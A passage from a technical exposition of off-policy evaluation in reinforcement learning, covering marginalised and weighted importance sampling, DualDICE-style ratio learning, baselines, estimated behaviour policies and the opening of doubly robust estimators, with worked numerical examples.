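The expected order returns when the problem is long enough. With the same 40/60 target policy and five decisions, the order is still reversed, with variances of 0.18 for ordinary importance sampling, 0.40 for per-decision weighting and 0.80 for marginalised weighting. At ten decisions per-decision weighting is best, with 0.68 against 1.17 for ordinary importance sampling and 1.6 for marginalised weighting. From 15 decisions on, marginalised weighting is best, and at 20 its variance is 3.2, against 8.1 for per-decision weighting and 28 for ordinary importance sampling. The exponential growth takes many decisions to matter because the two policies are very close, and the second moment of the importance weight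 is only 1.04 per decision.

### Exponential against quadratic growth

For long horizons, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that the variance of marginalised importance sampling grows no faster than H² if the visitation ratio and the single-step ratio are both bounded and the state distributions are reasonably smooth. A bounded visitation ratio means that the target policy never visits a state vastly more often than the behaviour policy does. Under the assumptions described earlier, the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially with H, and the variance of per-decision weighting usually does too.

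That proviso matters in the chain problem of Guo and colleagues, where the target policy always reaches the last state and the behaviour policy almost never does. The visitation ratio is itself exponential in H, so marginalised weighting does no better than the other two methods.

Quadratic growth in variance can also be the best achievable. Suppose the first decision sends the process down one of two chains, and later decisions have no effect. Each step earns 1 in the first chain and 0 in the second. The target policy always chooses the first chain, and the behaviour policy chooses each with probability 1/2. The exact marginalised weight is then 2 at every step of the first chain, so the estimate from one trajectory is either 2H or 0, with a variance of H². The errors at different steps are perfectly correlated because the first decision determines the chain for every later step. In the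 ten-step example the errors are independent, so the variance grows only in proportion to H.

### Learning the visitation ratio

In real problems nobody knows how often the target policy would visit each state. Ordinary methods for estimating the ratio of two distributions need samples from both, and the log contains samples from only one.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the growth in variance with trajectory length for processes that run indefinitely. It weights each reward by the ratio for the action taken, multiplied by the visitation ratio, which compares how often the two policies visit the state. Its first example is a circle of n states, where n is odd. One action moves a step clockwise and earns 1, and the other moves a step anticlockwise and earns 0. The behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability p, and the target policy moves anticlockwise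 with probability p. The second moment of the trajectory weight grows by a factor of (p³ + (1 − p)³) / (p × (1 − p)) per step, which is 3.25 when p = 0.8. The two policies are mirror images, so they spend equal time in every state. The visitation ratio is therefore 1 everywhere, and the right weight for each reward is the ratio for a single action.

In general the ratio has to be learned, and the method relies on a conservation law. Let d_π(s) be the long-run share of time that the target policy spends in state s. In a steady state, the flow into each state equals the flow out:

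d_π(s′) = Σ d_π(s) × π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a), summed over s and a.

The target policy's share d_π(s) equals w(s) × d_b(s), where w is the unknown ratio and d_b is the behaviour policy's share. With this substitution, the law requires the average of w(s) × ρ − w(s′) to be zero over the logged transitions that end in s′. Only the correct w satisfies this for every s′, up to a constant factor. Requiring w to average 1 over the logged data fixes that factor.

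For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and the first action always leads to A and the second to B. The policies are 80/20 and 50/50, as before. The behaviour policy spends half its time in each state and the target policy spends 80% of its time in A, so the true ratios are w(A) = 1.6 and w(B) = 0.4. Every logged transition into A used the first action, so it has ρ = 1.6, and these transitions came from A and B equally often. The average of w(s) × ρ over them is (1.6 + 0.4) / 2 × 1.6 = 1.6, which equals w(A).

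With many states, a log seldom contains two transitions into the same state, so averaging for each s′ separately is hopeless. Liu, Tang and colleagues instead multiply by a *test function* f and average over the whole log:

L(w, f) = E_b((w(s) × ρ − w(s′)) × f(s′)).

The correct w makes L(w, f) zero for every test function f. We can therefore estimate w by minimising the largest value of L(w, f)² over a family of test functions. In this *min-max* problem, w and f can both be neural networks trained against each other, as in generative adversarial networks. If the test functions come from a certain smooth family defined by a kernel (a similarity measure between states), the maximum has an exact formula and only w needs training.

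In the two-state case, take the wrong guess w = 1 everywhere and let f be 1 in A and 0 in B. Half the transitions end in A, and each contributes 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so L = 0.3 and the test function detects the error. Suppose each step spent in A earns 1. The target policy's true average reward is then 0.8, while the wrong guess gives 0.5, an error equal to L. Liu, Tang and colleagues prove that L(w, f) is exactly the error in the estimated value if f is the target policy's value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. Here, being in A is worth exactly 1 more than being in B, so f is the value function up to a constant. It is therefore enough for the family of test functions to contain the value function, even if it can't detect every error in w.

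They tested the method on a simulated taxi problem with 2,000 states, on balancing a pendulum, and on controlling traffic lights. In the taxi problem, it was nearly as accurate as running the target policy. Its error fell as trajectories lengthened, while the errors of trajectory and per-decision weighting rose, even in versions that divide by the sum of the weights.

### Ratios without a behaviour policy

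The loss above still contains the single-step ratio ρ, so the analyst must know the behaviour policy, and large ratios make training noisy. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) removes both problems and works on any collection of transitions, including a mixture from several unknown policies.

It starts from an elementary fact. The expression ½ × m × x² − n × x is smallest at x = n / m. Apply it to every state-action pair, with m the pair's share of the data and n its share under the target policy, counting later visits at a discount γ. The function x that minimises

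½ × E_data(x²) − E_target(x)

is the ratio we want. The first term is an average over the log, but the second needs data from the target policy.

The trick is to treat x as if it were a reward. Let ν(s, a) be the Q-function of the target policy for this imaginary reward, so that ν(s, a) = x(s, a) + γ × E(ν(s′, a′)), where a′ is the action the target policy would take in s′. The second term is the average discounted reward, which is also equal to (1 − γ) times the value of ν at the start of a trajectory. Estimating that takes only a sample of starting states and the target policy's own choices there. The whole objective, written in terms of ν, is

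½ × E_data((ν(s, a) − γ × E(ν(s′, a′)))²) − (1 − γ) × E_start(ν(s₀, a₀)).

The behaviour policy has disappeared. Once the best ν is found, the ratio is ν(s, a) − γ × E(ν(s′, a′)).

The first term squares an average over next states, but the log usually contains only one next state for each state-action pair, and squaring a single sample gives a biased estimate. To avoid this, Nachum and colleagues use the identity ½x² = max over ζ of (x × ζ − ½ζ²), which replaces the square with a second function, ζ, that is trained against ν. At the solution, ζ equals the ratio. The method needs the data to cover every state and action that the target policy visits, with ratios below some finite limit.

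Several later methods, such as GenDICE and GradientDICE, extend the same approach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that in this family, value functions can serve as the tests when learning ratios, and vice versa.

Min-max methods need a family of test functions rich enough to expose every wrong ratio that the training might settle on. This condition is hard to verify and can be restrictive. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, avoid test functions altogether. Their procedure begins with any guess for the ratio and improves it in rounds:

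1. Weight the logged state-action pairs by the current guess.
2. Move each pair one step forward, using the logged next state and an action drawn from the target policy.
3. Mix the result with starting states and actions, which get a share of 1 − γ.
4. Fit the ratio between this mixture and the original data, using a standard learner such as boosted trees or a neural network, and take it as the new guess.

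If the fitting were exact, every round would multiply the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ratio by at most γ. They show that this bound still holds with imperfect fitting as long as the learner can represent the true ratio. With γ = 0.99, though, 100 rounds are only guaranteed to cut the divergence to 37% of its starting value.

They also modify the procedure for cases where the target policy visits states or takes actions absent from the data. The true ratio does not exist in these cases, so the modified procedure counts only the time before the first uncovered state-action pair. If no reward is negative, the result is a lower bound on the policy's value, which seems more honest than extrapolating without saying so.

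### The price of a marginalised weight

Marginalised weighting relies on the state being *Markov*, meaning that the recorded state contains everything from the past that affects the future. Ordinary and per-decision importance sampling do not need this. Suppose the only reward in the ten-step example comes at the last decision, and equals 1 if the process took the first action at the first decision and 0 otherwise. The record still shows a single state. The true value is 0.8. Per-decision weighting gives 0.8 on average because the tenth weight includes the first ratio. The marginalised weight is only the last ratio, so the estimate converges to 0.5, the behaviour policy's value. A patient's chart that omits last week's drug would cause the same kind of error, and more data would not reduce it.

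The other drawback is that the ratio is an estimate. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that if the learned weights have a mean squared error of ε, the mean squared error of the value estimate is of order H² × (1 + ε). Quadratic growth in H is much better than exponential growth, but a biased ratio biases the value estimate, whereas per-decision weighting is unbiased when the action probabilities are known.

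The errors are also hard to notice. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no data point is labelled with its true ratio, and that no standard held-out loss exists for choosing between fitted models. It proposes correcting a fitted ratio with an increasing one-dimensional function, fitted to satisfy the same flow equation. In the experiments of *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), DualDICE produced some negative ratios, which is impossible for a ratio of two probabilities. An analyst can spot these errors from the sign, but not a positive ratio that is twice its true value.

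The ratio does not depend on the reward, so one fitted ratio can evaluate the same policy under many reward definitions. It can also be used as the weight in a doubly robust estimator.

In *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, Bossens and Thomas (2022) found that the relative accuracy of the learned ratio of Liu, Tang and colleagues depends on the problem. On a version of the taxi problem, they compared it with estimators that use products of ratios and divide by the sum of the weights. At a horizon of 10, the learned ratio had a mean squared error of 1.28, compared with 0.61 for trajectory weights and 0.72 for per-decision weights. At a horizon of 1,000, the errors were 232, 8,234 and 4,876, respectively. They also tested a short walk along a line that ends when the walker reaches either end. This process never settles into a steady state, so the method's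 conservation law does not hold. The learned ratio had a mean squared error between 533 and 804, while ordinary importance sampling stayed below 0.31.

### Dropping ratios outright

An analyst can also delete some of the ratios and accept whatever bias results. Guo and colleagues give a formula for that bias. Split the weight on a reward into two products, W₁ and W₂, where W₁ averages 1. Then

E(W₁ × W₂ × r) = E(W₂ × r) + Cov(W₁, W₂ × r).

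Deleting W₁ therefore changes the estimate's expected value by the covariance between W₁ and the rest of the product. If the two are uncorrelated, deleting W₁ adds no bias.

Sometimes the structure of the problem guarantees that the current state doesn't depend on earlier actions. In a taxi simulation by Guo and colleagues, the passenger waits at one of four places chosen at random, so just after the pickup the taxi is equally likely to be at any of the four, whatever policy it followed. The weights on later rewards can therefore omit the ratios from before the pickup. Omitting them cut the mean squared error of per-decision weighting by about a factor of ten.

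Without such a guarantee, the analyst can estimate the covariance. Guo and colleagues' *incremental importance sampling* keeps only the k most recent ratios for each reward, choosing the k that minimises the estimated variance plus the square of the estimated covariance. As the data grow, the variance term goes to zero and the algorithm eventually settles on a k with no bias, so the estimate is consistent. Guo and colleagues tested it on 50 short episodes joined together with a slight dependence between them, to imitate successive days of diabetes treatment or visits to a website. Its mean squared error was about a tenth of the next best estimator's.

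The algorithm has two weaknesses. First, it chooses k separately for each reward, which can make the error of the total much larger. In the ten-step example, keeping one ratio is unbiased with a variance of 0.64 per reward, while keeping none has a variance of 0.25 and a bias of −0.3. With four trajectories, keeping none gives the lower mean squared error for each reward, 0.09 + 0.25 / 4 ≈ 0.153 against 0.64 / 4 = 0.16. But the ten biases have the same sign and add up to −3, so the mean squared error of the total is about 9.6 with no ratios and 1.6 with one. Second, the algorithm has to estimate the covariance from the full weights. If the log lacks the rare trajectories with large weights, the estimated covariance will usually be too small, and deleting ratios will look safer than it is.

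Bossens and Thomas drop ratios by state instead of by time. If the action taken in a state doesn't affect what follows, the ratio there only adds noise. Their main test fits a rough model to the log, computes Q-values for the target policy, and marks a state as negligible if the Q-values of all its actions are nearly equal. The exponential growth in variance then depends on the number of visits to the remaining states. The bias is again a covariance, and it stays small if the model's Q-values are accurate.

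In many states of their walk along a line, the walker moves outwards whichever action it takes. With 17 positions, deleting the ratios in those states lowered the mean squared error of ordinary importance sampling from 0.30 to 0.003. Deleting ratios reduced the error about fivefold in an inventory problem with 100 episodes, but in the taxi problem it helped only a little and occasionally increased the error.

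The walk is also a natural example of per-decision weighting doing worse than ordinary importance sampling. Its mean squared error was 15.2, fifty times that of the ordinary estimator. Each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the right-hand end adds 8, so the shortest successful walk has a return of 1. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies this small total by a single weight. Per-decision weighting gives the final 8 and the earlier −1s different weights, so they no longer cancel.

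The most drastic cut, *one-step importance sampling*, keeps only the ratio for the current decision and doesn't correct for how likely each policy is to reach the state. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* used it over 32 puzzles because products of ratios were useless over its long trajectories. The data covered 1.5 billion puzzle attempts by 3.1 million users, and the model trained on sequences of 256 puzzles. The study also kept each ratio between 0.1 and 10, and the paper acknowledges that the result was biased. The reward for a puzzle was the share of moves the player got right, scaled up for puzzles rated above the player and down for those below.

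| Player's puzzle rating | Chess.com's policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100–600 | 16.9 | 57.4 |
| 600–1,000 | 19.5 | 39.2 |
| 1,000–1,500 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| Above 1,500 | 13.5 | 13.6 |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. However, one-step weights estimate how well the learned policy would choose the next puzzle for players whom Chess.com's policy has brought to their current state. They leave out the effect of earlier puzzles on the player, which is the reason for having a teaching policy. In the two-state case above, where the reward depends on being in A, one-step weights give 0.5 when the true answer is 0.8.

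The gain for the weakest players is also suspicious. Chess.com served puzzles rated at most 200 points above the player, and the highest possible reward for such a puzzle is e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, or about 48 over 32 puzzles. Raising ratios below 0.1 to 0.1 can add at most 10%, for a total of about 52. If the reported returns are sums over the 32 puzzles, as the figures for Chess.com's own policy suggest, the reported 57.4 is more than any policy could earn from the puzzles in the log. The weights probably averaged well above 1, which would happen if the assumed behaviour probabilities did not match the ones Chess.com used. Checking that the average weight is close to 1 takes one line of code and is worth doing before trusting any estimate of this kind.

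## Weighted importance sampling

Trajectory weights average 1 in the long run, but the weights in a particular log rarely do. Ordinary importance sampling ignores this and divides by the number of trajectories. *Weighted importance sampling*, also called self-normalised importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead:

V̂ = Σᵢ Wᵢ × Gᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ.

The five trajectories from the discussion of effective sample size took the first action 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 times. Their weights sum to 7.44, and their weighted returns sum to 58.2. Ordinary importance sampling gives 58.2 / 5 ≈ 11.6, although no trajectory's return can exceed 10. Weighted importance sampling gives 58.2 / 7.44 ≈ 7.8.

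The per-decision form normalises each step separately and then adds up the steps:

V̂ = Σₜ (Σᵢ Wₜ,ᵢ × rₜ,ᵢ / Σᵢ Wₜ,ᵢ).

The weights are never negative, so the trajectory form is a weighted average of the logged returns and always lies within their range. In the per-decision form, the same holds for the rewards at each step. Mahmood, van Hasselt and Sutton point out in *Weighted importance sampling for off-policy learning with linear function approximation* that the bound holds however large the ratios are. They also note that the method is best suited to cases where the returns vary little and the weights vary widely. If every return in the ten-step example were exactly 8, weighted importance sampling would always give 8, while the ordinary importance sampling estimate would still vary.

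### Bias

With one trajectory, the weight cancels, so the estimate is that trajectory's return. The expected value of the estimate is then the behaviour policy's value, which is 5 in the example, while the target policy's true value is 8.

The bias approaches zero as the log grows because the average weight converges to 1. In a large log of n trajectories, the bias is approximately −E_b(W² × (G − V)) / n, or −30.6 / n in the ten-step example. With 1,000 trajectories, the bias is about −0.03 and the standard error about 0.23. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n, so in large logs the bias is small compared with the standard error.

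*Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) measured this trade-off between bias and variance for ranked lists, normalising the weights separately at each position. With 32,000 logged rankings, normalising raised the squared bias of one estimator from 1.195 to 1.205, but its mean squared error fell because the variance fell by more. The improvement was larger for long rankings.

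### Large-sample variance

Subtract the true value V from the estimate:

V̂ − V = Σᵢ Wᵢ × (Gᵢ − V) / Σᵢ Wᵢ.

Divide the top and bottom by n. The bottom is then the average weight, which approaches 1. The top is an average of terms W × (G − V), whose mean is V − V = 0, so the variance of each term is its mean square. The variance of the estimate is therefore approximately

E_b(W² × (G − V)²) / n.

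The variance of ordinary importance sampling depends on the squared weight times the squared return. Weighted importance sampling replaces the squared return with the squared difference between the return and the true value. In the ten-step example, this lowers the variance per trajectory from 1,865 to 55, or from 2,082 to 272 with reward noise.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the effective sample size by setting this variance equal to that of direct sampling. The usual formula also assumes that the weight is unrelated to the return's squared distance from V under the target policy. In the example, the trajectories with the largest weights have returns of 9 and 10, so the variance of 35 that the formula implies is too low.

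The per-decision form has an even lower variance, 5.9 without reward noise and 84 with it. The table gives large-sample variances per trajectory without noise.

| Decisions | Ordinary | Weighted | Per-decision | Weighted per-decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1,865 | 55 | 279 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 166,000 | 4,250 | 8,700 | 133 |
| 50 | 10.5 billion | 250 million | 92 million | 1.4 million |

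The variance of the weighted forms eventually grows by about 36% per decision, as it does for the unweighted forms. In the last row, the formula for the weighted trajectory form is meaningless for logs of fewer than 400,000 trajectories, because it gives a variance above 625, the maximum for an estimate that must lie between 0 and 50. In these smaller logs, the estimate is close to the returns the behaviour policy happened to earn, and its error is mostly bias.

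A measured standard error can mislead here too. Many 50-trajectory logs contain no trajectory with nine or ten first actions. On these logs, weighted importance sampling gives a little over 7 on average, and the standard error measured from such a log is about 0.3, while the large-sample formula gives about 1.05.

### Exponentially many trajectories

Guo and colleagues prove that weighted importance sampling can need on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, using their chain problem, in which the only reward comes after H correct actions in a row. If no logged trajectory is fully correct, every weight is zero and the estimate is 0/0. They avoid this by letting the target policy make a mistake with a vanishingly small probability, which makes the estimate 0 instead. Once one correct trajectory appears, the estimate is exactly 1, the true value.

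The estimate is therefore wrong with probability (1 − 1/2ᴴ)ⁿ, which is also the size of its bias and its mean squared error. Reducing this probability to 0.1 takes about 2.3 × 2ᴴ trajectories, or 2,400 for ten decisions and 2.4 million for twenty. Normalising caps the error at 1, whereas ordinary importance sampling has a variance of 1,023 with a single trajectory of ten decisions. The weighted estimate is still wrong, however, unless the data include a correct trajectory.

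The analyst must choose what the weighted estimator returns when its denominator is zero. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) builds a family of problems in which the true value is either 1/4 or 3/4 and most logged episodes carry no information. Its weighted estimator returns 1/2 when no informative episode appears, an error of 1/4 whichever value is true.

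Importance sampling may need somewhat fewer samples than its variance suggests. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) cites a 2018 theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the required sample size is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log W under the target policy. In the ten-step example, this is about 7 trajectories. The requirement grows by 21% per decision instead of 36%, so 50 decisions need about 15,000 trajectories and 100 need about 235 million. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and an estimate from fewer trajectories is unlikely to be any good.

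### Subtracting a baseline instead

Normalisation is a control variate in disguise. In a large log, weighted importance sampling behaves like

β + (1/n) × Σᵢ Wᵢ × (Gᵢ − β)

with the *baseline* β set to V. As with other control variates, any fixed β leaves the estimate unbiased. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, ask why anybody should settle for β = V. The usual formula for the best coefficient gives β* = Cov(W, W × G) / Var(W), which need not equal V.

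Their proof has two steps. First, the difference between the weighted estimate and the estimate with β = V is an error term that changes the mean squared error only by an amount of order 1/n². Second, the variance at β = V exceeds the variance at β* by

(V × Var(W) − Cov(W, W × G))² / (n × Var(W)),

which is never negative and shrinks only as 1/n. So for large enough n the best baseline is at least as good, and it is strictly better unless β* happens to equal V.

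In the ten-step example, β* is 9.48, which is higher than the true value of 8 because most of the variance comes from trajectories with returns of 9 and 10. The baseline nearly cancels those returns and reduces the variance per trajectory from 55 to 9.9. With reward noise, the variance falls only from 272 to 226.

The theorem assumes independent data and bounded rewards and weights, and the sample size it requires can be very large. One step of the proof bounds the chance that the average weight is below one half by exp(−n / (2M²)), where M is the largest possible weight. With M = 110, as in the ten-step example, this bound is of little use until n reaches about 24,000.

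Estimating β* from the same log reintroduces a bias of order 1/n. Jeunen and Gupta suggest estimating the baseline on one part of the log and the value on the rest, which removes the bias. But β* depends mainly on rare trajectories with large weights. From a log with no trajectory that takes the first action nine or ten times, the analyst would estimate a baseline of about 7.9 and a value of about 7.5. That value is still better than the weighted estimate from the same log, but the improvement is much smaller than the theory predicts. The value estimate with a baseline also has no upper limit. With a baseline of 9.48, a single trajectory that takes the first action ten times gives an estimate of 67.

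Jeunen and Gupta themselves call self-normalisation a convenient default for very small samples. That seems right to me for long horizons as well, where almost every log is effectively a very small sample. For single decisions with moderate ratios and a few thousand records, I would use the baseline.

### Estimating a difference

Often the question is whether a new policy beats the current one, and an analyst can estimate the difference directly. For one decision, with current policy π′, each logged reward gets the weight

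(π(a) − π′(a)) / b(a).

Actions that both policies take equally often get a weight of zero. Their rewards are noisy but say nothing about the difference.

The standard alternative is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of the two policies and compares the average rewards. *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* (Jeunen, 2026) proves that this comparison is identical to inverse propensity scoring with the best baseline if the group assignment is treated as the action. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) replaces the group assignment with the action the user received. The behaviour policy is then the mixture of the two policies, and every user contributes to the comparison, whichever group they were in.

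Suppose the new policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the current policy chooses each with probability 0.5, and half the users get each policy. The mixture takes the first action with probability 0.65, so the difference estimator's weights are 0.3 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46 for the first action and −0.3 / 0.35 ≈ −0.86 for the second. In the A/B test, the weights are 2 for users on the new policy and −2 for users on the current one. If the actions have mean rewards of 1 and 0 and noise of variance 1, the variance per user is 4.82 for the A/B test and 0.40 for the difference estimator with the best baseline. The difference estimator's variance is provably never higher than the A/B test's, and it is lower if the policies share some actions and those actions have noisy outcomes.

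An uneven split of users between the two policies sometimes gives lower variance than an even one. In one simulation, the current policy put 95% of its probability on one safe action and the new policy spread half of its probability over 100 actions. Sending 81% of users to the new policy gave 18% less variance than an even split. In simulated rankings, the plain difference estimator became noisier than the A/B test once the two rankings differed enough, but a version with a baseline for each position was always less noisy than the A/B test. All these tests were synthetic. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) goes further by choosing the behaviour policy action by action, together with a learned control variate.

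None of this solves the problem of long horizons. If the current policy produced the log, the weight on a whole trajectory is W − 1, and the variance in the ten-step example falls only from 1,865 to 1,817.

### Estimating a behaviour policy that is already known

Suppose the log holds 100 single decisions from the 50/50 policy, and by chance 55 of them are the first action. With the true probabilities, the estimated value is 55 × 1.6 / 100 = 0.88. With the observed frequency of 0.55 in place of the true probability, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.55 and the estimate is exactly 0.8. Using the observed frequency corrects for the first action appearing more often in this log than the policy's true probability of 0.5 would predict.

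*Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* (Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, 2003) gives the classic proof, for single decisions, that weighting by estimated probabilities can have lower variance than weighting by the true ones. In its simplest example, each person's outcome is recorded with a known probability of 1/2. Weighting by this true probability gives a variance above the theoretical minimum, and the excess is the square of each type of person's expected outcome, averaged over people. Weighting by the fraction of each type whose outcomes were actually recorded reaches the minimum.

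In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) extended the use of estimated behavior-policy probabilities to trajectories. They prove that, if the fitted policy family contains the true policy, the estimate is consistent and its variance in large samples is no higher than with the true probabilities. The probabilities have to be estimated from the same log used for evaluation. In their tests, probabilities estimated from a separate log did worse than the true ones because they do not reflect the chance variation in the evaluation log.

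In the ten-step example, estimating a single probability for the first action lowers the variance of ordinary importance sampling only from 1,865 to 1,603, and barely changes that of weighted importance sampling, from 55 to 54. Hanna and colleagues also found, in a simulated control task, that estimated probabilities improved ordinary and per-decision importance sampling but not the weighted form.

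Fitting the behaviour policy to the history of earlier actions can help much more, even when the true policy ignores history. With the full history, the estimated probability of a sequence equals its frequency in the log. If rewards and transitions are deterministic and every possible sequence appears at least once, the value estimate is exact. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues explain the gain as a hidden correction by a fitted reward model, similar to a doubly robust estimator, in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025). They prove that a longer history never increases the large-sample variance of ordinary or per-decision importance sampling.

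But the ten-step example has 1,024 possible sequences. With full-history probabilities, each distinct sequence in the log counts once, weighted by its probability under the target policy, and missing sequences count as zero. The estimate then averages 0.38 with a log of 50 trajectories and about 5 with a log of 1,000, while the true value is 8. Zhou and colleagues' bound on this kind of bias includes the square of the largest possible trajectory weight, so the bound can also grow exponentially with the horizon. They suggest choosing the history length by weighing the estimated variance against a penalty for length. In marginalised importance sampling, however, a longer history increases the variance, because it turns the marginalised weight back into a product of ratios.

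Flexible models can also overfit. In Hanna and colleagues' tests on a simulated hopping robot, a smaller neural network gave value estimates with about 25% lower mean squared error than the network that best predicted held-out actions.

### When the behaviour policy is wrong

A systematic error in the behaviour probabilities does more harm than a noisy estimate, because it multiplies over steps. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the bias can grow exponentially with the horizon H. If the analyst's probabilities are 10% too low at every step of a chain like that of Guo and colleagues, ordinary importance sampling overstates the value by a factor of 1/0.9ᴴ, which is 2.9 after ten decisions and 194 after 50.

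Normalising the weights cancels much of this error. Suppose the analyst in the ten-step example believes the behaviour policy takes the first action 45% of the time. The weights then average 1.98, and ordinary importance sampling converges to 16.4, while weighted importance sampling converges to 8.3.

The weights should average 1 in every state, but a single denominator only makes them average 1 overall. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues instead divide each weight by the average weight among similar states, with a *bandwidth* that sets how similar they must be. A very wide bandwidth gives ordinary self-normalisation. If states are continuous and the bandwidth is very narrow, every weight is divided by itself, and the estimate becomes the behaviour policy's average reward. Spear and colleagues choose the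 bandwidth whose local averages best predict held-out weights, but concede that this is only indirectly related to the accuracy of the value estimate.

The kernel version was tested on classification data sets turned into single-decision problems. When the assumed behaviour policy was wrong, it had a lower error than weighted importance sampling on six of seven data sets, for example 0.105 compared with 0.139 on heart-rhythm records. When the behaviour policy was correct, the two were usually indistinguishable. On the one data set with continuous rewards, the kernel version had the higher error, 0.065 compared with 0.057.

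## Doubly robust estimators

The baseline in the previous section subtracts the same number from every return. A fitted Q-function can subtract a different number for each state and action, which removes more of the variance. It also gives an estimate of the policy's value without importance weights. Doubly robust estimators start from that estimate and use the weights only to correct it.

### The direct method

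The *direct method* estimates the value from a fitted model alone. For one decision, the analyst fits a function r̂(s, a) that predicts the reward, then averages Σₐ π(a | s) × r̂(s, a) over the logged states. For a sequence, the analyst can work backwards. Regress the last reward on the last state and action, and average the predictions over the target policy's action probabilities to get the value of the last state. Add this to the previous reward, regress the sum on the previous state and action, and continue to the first decision. The result is a fitted Q-function, Q̂, and the estimate is the average over logged starting states of

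V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × Q̂(s, a).

In the ten-step example, the regression only has to estimate the average reward of each action. Without reward noise, it recovers the averages, 1 and 0, exactly once the log contains both actions, and the estimate is 8. With noise, the variance is about 13.6 per trajectory, compared with 2,082 for ordinary importance sampling.

If the model leaves out the action, it predicts 0.5 for every decision and gives an estimate of 5. With more data, the estimate converges to 5, and the standard error does not reveal the bias. Real modelling mistakes are subtler but cause bias in the same way. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this bias is hard to quantify because there is generally no way to measure how far the true function is from those a regression can express.

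*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* reports the bias of the direct method and inverse propensity scoring on nine classification data sets. The task was to estimate the error rate of a trained classifier, which served as the target policy. For each test example, the log recorded only whether one randomly drawn label was correct. With a linear model, the direct method's estimates were off by 0.063 to 0.281, and nearly all of this error was bias. Inverse propensity scoring had a bias of at most 0.006, but on the two smallest data sets, with 214 and 336 examples, its variance was so large that the direct method was more accurate.

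### Correcting the model with weights

For one decision, the doubly robust estimator adds a weighted correction to the model's prediction:

V̂(s) + ρ × (r − r̂(s, a)).

For a single decision in the example, suppose the model predicts rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 instead of the true 1 and 0. The direct estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the log contains the first action, the doubly robust estimate is 0.76 + 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.92. If it contains the second, the estimate is 0.76 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two cases are equally likely, so the estimate averages 0.8, the true value. Its variance is 0.014, compared with 0.64 for inverse propensity scoring. With reward noise, the variance falls proportionally much less, from 2.00 to 1.37, because the model cannot predict the noise.

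The name refers to what happens when the analyst has to estimate the behaviour policy too. If b̂ is the estimated probability and r(s, a) the true average reward, the bias is

E_π((1 − b / b̂) × (r̂ − r)).

The bias of the doubly robust estimator depends on the product of the errors in the reward model and the behaviour probabilities, so it is zero if either is right. Suppose the analyst thinks the behaviour policy takes the first action 45% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Inverse propensity scoring then overstates the value by 0.089, the direct method understates it by 0.04, and the doubly robust estimator overstates it by 0.013.

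On the nine data sets, the doubly robust estimator was about as unbiased as inverse propensity scoring and usually more accurate. Its root mean squared error was 0.030 against 0.049 on a letter-recognition task, though on two other data sets there was almost no difference. Another experiment in the same paper used records of about 3.9 million visitors to an internet portal, who made 23.8 visits each on average. The task was to estimate that average after most of the visit counts were hidden, with known probabilities that depended on the visitor. The doubly robust estimator had 13.6% less error on average than inverse propensity scoring, a modest gain from a linear model with about 5,000 features.

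### Many decisions

Jiang and Li extend the estimator to sequences by noticing that per-decision importance sampling can run backwards. Start from zero after the last decision. At each earlier decision, add the reward to the running total and multiply by the ratio:

Pₜ = ρₜ × (rₜ + Pₜ₊₁).

Each step looks like a single decision whose reward is rₜ + Pₜ₊₁, and the average of that reward is Q(sₜ, aₜ). The one-decision correction therefore applies at every step:

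Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)),

and D₁ is the trajectory's estimate.

For example, the three-decision trajectory from earlier contains the first action, then the second, then the first. With the bad model, which predicts 0.5 for each remaining decision, working backwards gives D₃ = 0.5 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.3, D₂ = 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 1.12 and D₁ = 1.5 + 1.6 × 0.62 ≈ 2.49. Per-decision importance sampling gave 2.62 for this trajectory, and the true value is 2.4.

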